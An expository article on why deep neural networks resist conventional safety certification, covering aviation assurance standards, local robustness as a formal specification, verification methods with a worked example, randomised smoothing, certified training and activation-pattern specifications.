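# Formal specifications and safety certification of deep neural networks in safety-critical applications

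## How safety-critical software is certified and why neural networks do not fit

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. It runs in aircraft, cars and medical devices. In regulated industries, an authority has to certify that a product meets the applicable safety rules before it enters service. Traditionally, engineers provide the evidence by writing down what the software must do, then showing that the finished program does that and nothing else.

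Deep neural networks do not fit this pattern because their behaviour comes from examples rather than written instructions. They usually lack a full specification of what they must do, and nobody can tell what they will do by inspecting them. How much this obstructs certification depends on the task. Where an older algorithm or a law of physics already determines the right answer, engineers can state exact conditions and sometimes prove that a network meets them. No such conditions exist for recognising a pedestrian or a diseased retina. Developers instead measure performance over many cases, or substitute for a specification the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the answer.

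### From hazard to line of code

The conventional method is most explicit in civil aviation, where it is set out mainly in ARP4754, a recommended practice for developing aircraft systems from the standards body SAE International, and DO-178C, guidance on airborne software from the US non-profit RTCA. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways each aircraft function could fail and the consequences of each failure. The severity of those consequences sets the function's assurance level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect), which determines how rigorous the development must be. Each piece of hardware and software that implements the function then receives its own level.

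Nobody calculates a failure rate for the software. According to AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report on machine learning from an aerospace research consortium whose project team included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), safety assessments treat software purely qualitatively. They assume that development at the assigned level has kept out any design error that could contribute to a hazard. The safety argument therefore depends on the development process, which in turn depends on requirements.

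Suppose the hazard analysis for a small transport aircraft finds that taking off with a cargo door open is dangerous. The system requirement is that the aircraft shall warn the crew of an open door. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which describes the software's externally visible behaviour: the software shall light the door warning whenever the front or the rear door sensor reads "open". A low-level requirement adds enough detail for a programmer to work from: set Warn to true if Front_Open or Rear_Open is true, and otherwise to false. The code is one line, `Warn := Front_Open or Rear_Open`. The team records links from that line to the low-level requirement, then to the high-level requirement, the system requirement and the hazard.

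Engineers call this linking traceability, and it has to work in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, describes it as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This lets the team find missing functions and code that has no requirement. The team has to remove or account for such code because it could cause unexpected behavior in flight.

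Testing follows the same links. The team derives its tests from the requirements, then measures how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. The second step is needed because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer might write "red is on if the red lamp is lit", another "red is on if neither green nor yellow is lit". The two versions agree when exactly one lamp is lit, but if all the bulbs fail, only the second reports that red is on. A tester who sees only the requirement cannot know which version was written. If the tests do not run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

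For the most critical software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Testing the door warning with both doors open and then with both closed would not reveal that a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". MC/DC also requires tests with only the front door open and only the rear door open, which would reveal the error. MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* inputs, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report expressions with 36 or more conditions in real airborne code. Testing every combination of 36 independent inputs at a hundred cases a second would take nearly 22 years.

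| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | Every statement, every decision both ways, and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Every statement |
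| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | None, though tests must cover the high-level requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula arranged in layers of nodes, or neurons. Each node takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest activation function in work on verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone:

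output = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

The first layer holds the input, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel, and the last gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden, and a network with two or more of them counts as deep. Even AVSI's toy network, with three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes each and two outputs, has 102 weights. Networks that interpret camera images have millions of weights or more.

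Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that most aviation proposals use, developers collect *m* examples, each an input *x*ᵢ paired with the correct output *y*ᵢ. A loss function ℓ scores how far the network's answer lies from the correct one, and a training algorithm adjusts all the weights *w* in small steps to reduce the average loss:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*m*) Σ ℓ(*w*, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ))

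Developers often add a term to the training objective that favours simpler networks. They then test the network on examples held back from training to estimate how well it generalises, meaning how reliably it produces correct outputs for new inputs. For safety-critical use, AVSI recommended freezing the weights at that point so that the network used in flight is the one the assessors examined. However, no one writes a rule connecting inputs to outputs at any stage.

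### Where the chain breaks

If a camera replaces the two door sensors and a network judges from the picture whether a door is open, the high-level requirement stays the same. But the low-level requirement can no longer be written, because no one can tell a programmer which arrangements of pixels show an open door in rain, at night, with a loader standing in front of it. The team gathers labelled photographs instead. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) describe this change as intent that emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements.

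A neural network has no low-level requirements to which engineers can trace its weights. They can inspect every weight, but the weights do not describe intended behaviour, and no one can say which ones deal with rain, for example. Tracing backwards from the implementation therefore cannot show that the network has no unintended functions. AVSI suggests that pruning, which removes the weights and nodes that contribute least to the output, is partly analogous to deleting dead code. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a network with little loss of performance. The analogy is weak because programmers identify dead code by the lack of any requirement behind it, while pruning selects what to remove by the size of its effect. Engineers still cannot trace the remaining weights to requirements.

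Structural coverage also fails for neural networks, because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is a short routine that repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, and any input executes nearly all of it. Every neuron takes some part in every answer, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, so a single test case, such as one photograph of a closed door, can yield 100% coverage.

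The earlier *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) found that MC/DC is either trivial or hopeless, depending on the activation function. With the smooth arctangent function, a neuron contains no branch, and one test is enough. With ReLU, each neuron amounts to an if-then-else statement, and the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The ReLU argument assumes a stricter criterion than MC/DC, which requires each branch to go both ways but does not require every combination of branches across the program. Even so, a test set that switched every neuron on and off would give an assessor little useful evidence. In ordinary code, an untested branch is informative because some requirement ought to explain it, but no requirement explains an individual neuron. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning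 Enabled Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe of NASA similarly concludes that neuron coverage is not difficult to achieve and not very meaningful.

Lost confidence in the software also reduces confidence in the aircraft. Designers protect against hardware faults by running the same function on several computers, which makes sense only if the software is correct. If a neural network misreads a wet door, three copies of it will make the same mistake. Testing alone cannot easily restore that confidence. AVSI cites a 1993 argument by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that black-box testing cannot practicably provide the confidence that life-critical systems need.

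Two industry documents recorded these findings, the AVSI report in mid-2020 and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* in April 2021. The *Statement of Concerns*, which SAE produced with its European counterpart EUROCAE, reviewed the existing software, hardware and system standards for compatibility with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both documents concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own. AVSI held that the existing guidance still applied to any hardware or software that runs a network, but that it needed additions.

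The FAA was then exploring a less prescriptive scheme called the Overarching Properties, under which an applicant argues that the stated intent is right, that the implementation fulfils it, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. AVSI thought the scheme suited machine learning but judged that these arguments would be no easier to make.

### Two separate gaps

Two different things are missing, and discussions often run them together. The first is a formal specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define this as a precise, mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. For a network that computes a function *f*, it typically takes the form of a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs:

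for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds

With door sensors, *P* is "the front or the rear sensor reads open" and *Q* is "the warning is lit", but no one can write an equivalent *P* for camera images.

Neural networks also lack a symbolic model, an explicit, human-readable description of how the system behaves, written in equations, rules or code. The one-line door program is its own symbolic model. The verification researchers at Logical Hacking point out that standards such as EN 50128 (safety) and the Common Criteria (security) presuppose an implementation of this kind, which a trained network does not provide. A network with frozen weights is an exact formula that programs called verifiers can analyze, but people cannot tell what it will do by reading it.

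Seshia and colleagues list the two gaps as separate challenges, and cases with only one of them are easy to find. In their 2018 survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort a list. The complete specification fits in one sentence: the output must contain the same items, in order. The weights are still as opaque as any other network's. Goodloe gives the example of a network that replaces a conventional program for managing an aircraft's fuel because the network needs less computing power. A more recent case is the virtual sensor in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). A helicopter has a true weight, so the sensor's developers could write requirements in terms of the error in the estimate.

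The reverse case is a pedestrian detector programmed by hand, with readable rules about edges and proportions. Reviewers can inspect every line of the code, but they still have no definition of a pedestrian to check it against. AVSI traces this point to Bernd Spanfelner and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that a driver-assistance system's perception of its environment cannot be fully specified. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, given many gigabytes of bird photographs.

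Both gaps appear in Gariel and colleagues' comparison of two ways for an aircraft to detect other traffic. With radar, physics describes each step from the emitted pulse to the returning echo, and well-understood algorithms process the result, so an engineer can build the safety argument from the bottom up. With a camera and a neural network, too much about light, weather and background is hard to model, so the engineer has to work from the top down, measuring the performance of the whole system and arguing statistically from the results.

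The missing specification looks like the harder of the two problems. Given a specification, a verifier can in principle check a network that no human understands, although the network may be too large for it. Even a complete understanding of the weights would not show whether the network was right if there were no specification to compare it with. Goodloe reviewed testing, formal proof, monitoring during operation and explanation tools, and found that the first three all need what he calls actionable specifications. He considers explanations useful to developers for debugging and to investigators for reconstructing accidents, but it is unclear what they add to assurance.

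One partial remedy is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions", which for a camera are endless. The car industry responded by listing the roads, speeds and weather for which developers had tested a vehicle and keeping the vehicle within those conditions. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) applies the idea to aircraft, where the domain describes the inputs for which a network's behaviour is designed. This narrows *P*, the conditions under which the network must be right, but leaves open *Q*, what being right consists of. Even *P* stays informal, because "light rain at dusk" describes the world rather than the pixels the network receives.

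### Whether data can serve as the specification

If no one can write a specification for a neural network, its labelled examples might serve as one. Labelled photographs tie inputs to required outputs, and a team can review them and control their versions much as it would a requirements document. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network's specification is its data together with any conventional rules that apply, such as traffic law, and that certification should therefore include validating the data.

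Their own experiment is good evidence against the strong form of the claim. They studied a network that suggests manoeuvres for a car on a motorway. It takes in 84 numbers describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and gives a probability distribution over sideways velocity and acceleration. One safety rule was that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when another vehicle is on the left. The researchers checked that the training data contained no example of that manoeuvre, then trained networks of several sizes on the same data. They translated each network into linear constraints and used a solver to compute the largest sideways velocity it could suggest with a vehicle on the left.

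The maximum velocity was 0.47 metres per second for a network with four layers of 20 neurons and 2.11 metres per second for one with four layers of 25. With layers of 60 neurons, the solver ran out of time looking for the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity could never exceed 3 metres per second. Not all of the networks satisfied the safety rule.

Networks trained on the same clean data therefore had worst cases that differed by more than a factor of four. This can happen with any finite set of examples, because the examples constrain a function only at those points, and any number of functions agree there and differ elsewhere. The experiment was small and the networks varied in size, so it does not indicate how common such divergence is. It does show that a network can agree with the data and still break the rule, so identifying the acceptable networks required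 a rule that a person had written.

A formal specification covers every input that satisfies *P*, whereas training minimises the average loss over *m* examples, so a network can fail badly on a rare input and still have an excellent average. The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues notes that many guarantees about accuracy on new inputs assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the training data, and that this assumption itself needs specifying. AVSI concluded that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". It may be incomplete or unrepresentative, and engineers cannot infer a level of safety from it as they can from a traditional specification.

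A more modest proposal is to extract specifications from the data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests studying how the samples are distributed in the space of possible inputs. Goodloe sees promise in topology, which can identify features of the data's overall shape that any faithful network should reflect, but he describes this as basic research some way from industrial use.

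Another approach, which Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to specify the behavior of the whole vehicle and leave its vision network unspecified. For automatic emergency braking, the car must stay more than a safe minimum distance Δ from any obstacle whenever it is moving. This requirement is exact and can be stated without referring to pixels. However, Seshia and colleagues acknowledged in a 2018 survey that the constraints engineers can derive from such a requirement only guide the search for failures and do not specify the network itself.

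Engineers can still write partial specifications, which are conditions that a correct network must meet but that do not guarantee correctness. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that a complete specification of a deep-learning model is unattainable and recommends research on partial ones. Most of the effort has gone into local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged. Goodloe attributes its popularity to the fact that it is one of the few properties of such networks that anyone knows how to write down.

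## Robustness to input perturbations as a specification

Interest in local robustness grew out of a weakness in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the network get it wrong. For an image *x* with *k* pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label *l*, they wanted the change *r* that solves

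minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵏ

where ‖*r*‖₂ is the overall size of the change. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation routine that finds an approximate one. It worked for every image they tried on every network they studied, and people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.65% of the brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

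Random testing would not have found these perturbations. One of the networks, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, misclassified only 1.64% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, but changes computed specifically for this network, averaging 0.058 per pixel, made it misclassify every digit.

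Inputs altered to fool one network can also fool others trained separately. Digits altered to fool a network with 200-node layers also fooled one with 100-node layers about 20% of the time, and the effect carried over even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. A second, independently trained network is therefore an imperfect backup for the first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone does not explain it. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a tiny adversarial change can alter the output of virtually any undefended model.

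### What the property requires

Szegedy and colleagues had expected networks to be stable because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. Local robustness turns that expectation into a requirement. For a reference input *x*₀ and a perturbation radius ε:

for every *x*: if ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε, then class *f*(*x*) = class *f*(*x*₀)

Robustness is a formal specification of the kind described earlier. The input condition *P* is that *x* lies within ε of the reference input, and the output condition *Q* is that the network assigns both inputs the same class. Mathematicians call the set of inputs that satisfy *P* a ball, whatever its shape.

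The shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes four common norms. The last column below shows the size, under each norm, of a change of 0.3 in one input and −0.4 in another.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of inputs changed | 2 |
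| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 0.5 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any single input | 0.4 |

Most verification work uses L∞, which lets every pixel change at once as long as none changes by more than ε.

Some definitions replace the class *f*(*x*₀) with the correct label for *x*₀. A network that classifies every image as "cat" satisfies the definition based on *f*(*x*₀) at any radius, but it fails the one based on the correct label for every image of something else.

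For regression, where the network outputs a number, the usual requirement is that the output stays within a tolerance δ of its value at the reference input *x*₀: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applied this kind of condition to networks that steer a gliding drone. It searched for the threshold at which each network would pass, rather than fixing the tolerance beforehand.

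Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the many versions in the literature differ in three choices: which altered inputs to admit, how to measure distance, and what change in behaviour counts as a failure. All the versions above are local, because they concern one reference input. Global robustness covers a whole region Ω of inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a single output as:

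for every *x* and *x*′ in Ω: if ‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ ε, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ δ

Both inputs now vary, so a verifier has to compare two runs of the network, usually by analysing two copies of it together. A global rule for classifiers also cannot forbid all label changes between nearby inputs. If no step of size ε changed the label, the network would have to give every image the same label, because a chain of such steps could link any two images. The rule has to limit changes in the network's scores, as this one does, or exempt inputs near the boundary between classes.

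### Why it can be written down

Robustness can be specified without defining what a picture shows. A person labels one picture "dog", and the specification requires the network to give the same label to every picture within a chosen radius of it. The specification needs only a reference input, its label and a radius, so the same formula works for traffic signs, runways and tumours.

Robustness around single points is one of several specifications oriented to machine learning. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on autonomous vehicles, overstated its position by calling it the only one available. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) lists others, including a fairness condition under which a loan decision must not change when only the applicant's gender does, and a condition that reordering a list of inputs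 must not affect the result. Like robustness, these specifications compare the network's answers with one another, so nobody has to define the right answer.

### Proving robustness on a small network

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The network outputs class A if the margin *m* is positive and class B if it is negative. At the reference input (1, 0.5), *h*₁ is 1.5 and *h*₂ is 0.5, so *m* = 1 and the output is A. The verifier must determine whether *m* stays positive when each input moves by up to ε.

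Interval bound propagation, the least computationally demanding method, computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take and passes these ranges to the next layer. Here *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.5 − 2ε and *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 0.5 + 2ε. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives *m* ≥ 1 − 4ε, which proves robustness for any radius below 0.25.

This bound is too pessimistic. The lowest *h*₁ requires *x*₁ to be as small as possible, while the highest *h*₂ requires it to be as large as possible, and *x*₁ cannot be both. Intervals do not capture this dependency because they bound each neuron separately.

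Linear bound propagation keeps it by bounding each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs. A ReLU whose input *z* is always positive is already linear. If *z* can range from a negative value *l* to a positive value *u*, the ReLU has a bend, and the verifier covers it from above with a straight line. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use this standard form:

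ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

When ε = 0.4, the input to *h*₂ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, so *h*₂ ≤ 0.8125(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.3). Subtracting this bound from *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives *m* ≥ 0.1875*x*₁ + 1.8125*x*₂ − 0.24375. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, reached when both inputs are at their lowest values, 0.6 and 0.1. The network is therefore robust at this radius, which interval bounds could not prove. For any ε between 0.25 and 0.75, the same calculation gives *m* ≥ 1.25 − 3ε, which proves robustness for ε up to about 0.417.

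At ε = 0.45 the linear bound is −0.1 and the proof fails. The input that produces this value, (0.55, 0.05), is a false counterexample, since running the network on it gives *m* = +0.1. The bound is lower because the straight line overestimates *h*₂ at this input.

Branch and bound removes such errors by splitting the problem into cases. In the usual procedure, described by Fukuda and colleagues, the verifier first tries a bound that is quick to compute on the whole ball. If the bound fails and the suspected counterexample turns out to be false, the verifier picks a neuron and treats positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

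The example needs only one split, on whether *h*₂ is active. If *h*₂ is active, *m* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 1 − 2ε. If *h*₂ is inactive, *m* = *h*₁, which is at least 1.5 − 2ε. Both bounds are positive for every radius below 0.5. At 0.5 the margin can reach zero, and at 0.6 the verifier finds a real counterexample. The input (1, −0.1) gives *h*₁ = 0.9, *h*₂ = 1.1 and *m* = −0.2, so the network classifies it as B.

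| Radius ε | Interval lower bound on *m* | Linear lower bound on *m* | True minimum of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | −1.40 | −0.55 | −0.20 |

All three methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Only branch and bound is also complete, meaning it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, the network may still satisfy it.

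This network is also simple enough for a global result. Moving each input by at most ε never changes *m* by more than 2ε, wherever the inputs start. Every input is therefore locally robust for every radius below half the size of its margin. Such a result would be far more useful to a certifier than a list of local ones. But Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report that global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as those that local verifiers can handle. Developers therefore usually check the balls around a set of test inputs and treat the result as an estimate of global robustness.

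### Why exact answers are expensive

Each split doubles the number of cases, so *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number is usually much smaller, because many neurons stay active or inactive throughout the ball and need no split, as *h*₁ did in the example. A larger radius makes the requirement stricter, and it also makes the proof harder because more neurons need a split.

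No known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which also introduced a verifier for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, proved that the problem is NP-complete. They did so by translating a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

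*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network computes "not *q*" as 1 − *q*, and extra neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. A final neuron adds the results for all *n* clauses, and its output can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

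*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the difficulty remains even with one hidden layer and one output. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but a proof of robustness has to rule out counterexamples throughout the ball, and no general method is known for keeping such proofs short. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) showed that proving robustness is co-NP-complete for several versions of the property.

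### Randomised smoothing

A different approach replaces the network with one that is easier to reason about. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the original classifier *f* on each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. The smoothed classifier *g* is:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest probability that *f*(*x* + noise) = *c*

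A small shift of the input changes the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot swing suddenly. If the leading class has probability *p*_A, the runner-up has *p*_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then *g* gives the same answer within an L2 radius of

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 84% to 16%, *R* is about 0.5. The calculation does not depend on the structure of *f*, so the method works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

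The true probabilities are unknown, however, so the procedure has to estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. The resulting guarantee is statistical, and the stated radius is wrong with a chosen small probability α. This probability describes sampling error, so an engineer cannot use it in a safety assessment as a failure rate in service. The guarantee also applies to *g*, not *f*, so the deployed product has to run the slow, repeated vote. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* identifies this slowness as the method's main weakness.

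Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier was correct and certifiably robust to L2 changes smaller than 0.5 on 49% of images. No other certified defence had been feasible on ImageNet. This radius is still small, because an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image alters each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale. More noise can give a larger radius but obscures more of the picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports several negative results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

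### Training for provable robustness

Developers can also train a network so that verifiers find it easier to prove robust. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each example. Robust training minimises the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each example, which is as hard to compute exactly as verification itself. Adversarial training estimates this worst loss from below, by searching for a bad input. The networks it produces resist attacks better, but the search may have missed something worse. Certified training estimates the worst loss from above, using a sound verifier's bounds, and usually combines it with the ordinary loss:

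κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case bound

The best current methods compute the bound with intervals, the loosest technique in the worked example. This can work well because training can change the network so that intervals give tighter bounds. Near the reference input, the example's margin is 2*x*₂. A network that computed ReLU(2*x*₂) − ReLU(−2*x*₂) would give the same answers there, and intervals alone would be enough to prove it robust up to 0.5 instead of 0.25.

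Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that networks trained for certified robustness generally perform far worse on unaltered data than conventional ones. They also found that researchers had compared training methods unfairly, by reporting only one trade-off between accuracy and robustness for each. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method automatically across the whole range of trade-offs. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger perturbation radii. No method was best throughout the range. Choosing a network for a safety case is therefore difficult, because one that is provably stable on more inputs may also be wrong on more of them.

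### Robustness and the random seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that certified robustness can also depend heavily on the random seed used in training. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then gave a leading verifier five minutes per image to prove each network robust on the same 100 test images. At ε = 0.007, it succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

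Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface, training networks to detect frost. Accuracy varied by 0.198 points and certified robustness by up to 11.8 points. They also split the 100 images in half to see whether the same networks did well on both halves. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 for MNIST but as low as 0.311 for the Mars images.

The study used only one architecture and ten seeds per task. An image counted as certified only if the verifier finished in time, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were. Le and Cao also compared their figures with the improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals, and concluded that chance could account for most of the gains. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they trained their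 networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for provable robustness may vary less.

The finding still matters for certification because test accuracy hardly distinguished these networks. It therefore doesn't indicate how robust any one of them is, and a developer who retrains a network has to verify it again. Le and Cao also argue that developers should not just train many networks and keep the most robust. This objection is weak for the checked inputs, since a proof about a frozen network holds however the developer chose it. It is stronger for other inputs, because the Mars results suggest that the most robust network on one set of images may not be the most robust on new ones.

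### How well robustness works as a specification

A specification should cover the inputs that a system will meet in service. Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of inputs that someone has already collected, and these are small and far apart. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart and most were much further, so balls with a radius below 0.165 would not touch, and typical radii are much smaller. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the verifiable neighbourhoods of MNIST's training images contained none of its test images, which are also ordinary handwritten digits.

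Collecting more data helps little. Geng and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are often closer to a training image than the nearest other genuine image is. A ball around the training image that is large enough to reach that genuine image would therefore also contain inputs that the network gets wrong.

The property also depends on the label of the reference input. If the label is wrong, the specification requires the network to be wrong throughout the ball. Geng and colleagues give an example from MNIST of a digit labelled 7 that their analysis placed among the 1s. Some definitions compare outputs only with the network's own answer. A mistaken network can pass these, because the certificate shows only that the answer is constant, and its correctness still has to be established by the label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used smoothing certificates in this way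 to find wrong answers that stay the same throughout a certified ball.

Whoever writes the specification must also justify the radius. Meng and colleagues point out that a result for too small a radius means little, and that if the radius is too large, the altered input may really belong to another class. Researchers often choose the radius for reasons unrelated to safety. One benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), a contest between verifiers, set the radius for each image by a binary search meant to make the problem challenging for the tools. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but it gives no reason to think that an aircraft or a car needs robustness at that radius. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which relaxes the property by allowing a small share of the ball to be misclassified, recommends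 setting the radius for misclassified inputs in advance, based on the application's requirements. A measured limit on sensor noise could provide this basis.

The choice of norm also needs justification. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a cropped version of it should count as similar. Under the L∞ norm, they usually do not. For example, shifting a black-and-white image sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which is the largest possible change under this norm, although a person would barely notice it. Changes in weather or viewpoint and stickers on signs cause the same problem in practice.

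### Specifications based on activation patterns

Geng and colleagues addressed the problem of small neighbourhoods by defining the input condition in terms of the network's neuron activations. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and images of the same class tend to share part of this pattern even when their pixels are very different. A neural activation pattern specifies some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. The specification then requires the network to assign label *i* to every input that matches the pattern for class *i*.

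Geng and colleagues extract the pattern for a class by running its training images through the network and counting how often each neuron is active. With a threshold of 0.99, a neuron goes on the active list if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and on the inactive list if it is active for at most 1%. A lower threshold makes the pattern stricter. At 1.00, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero fit the pattern for zero, but so do 20 images of other digits. At 0.99, 775 zeros and one image of another digit fit, and at 0.90 only 111 zeros do. A standard verifier can check such patterns, and verified ones covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, whereas the neighbourhoods of training images covered none. Geng and colleagues also combined the two ideas by considering only those inputs in a ball that fit the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this let them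 verify radii up to ten times larger.

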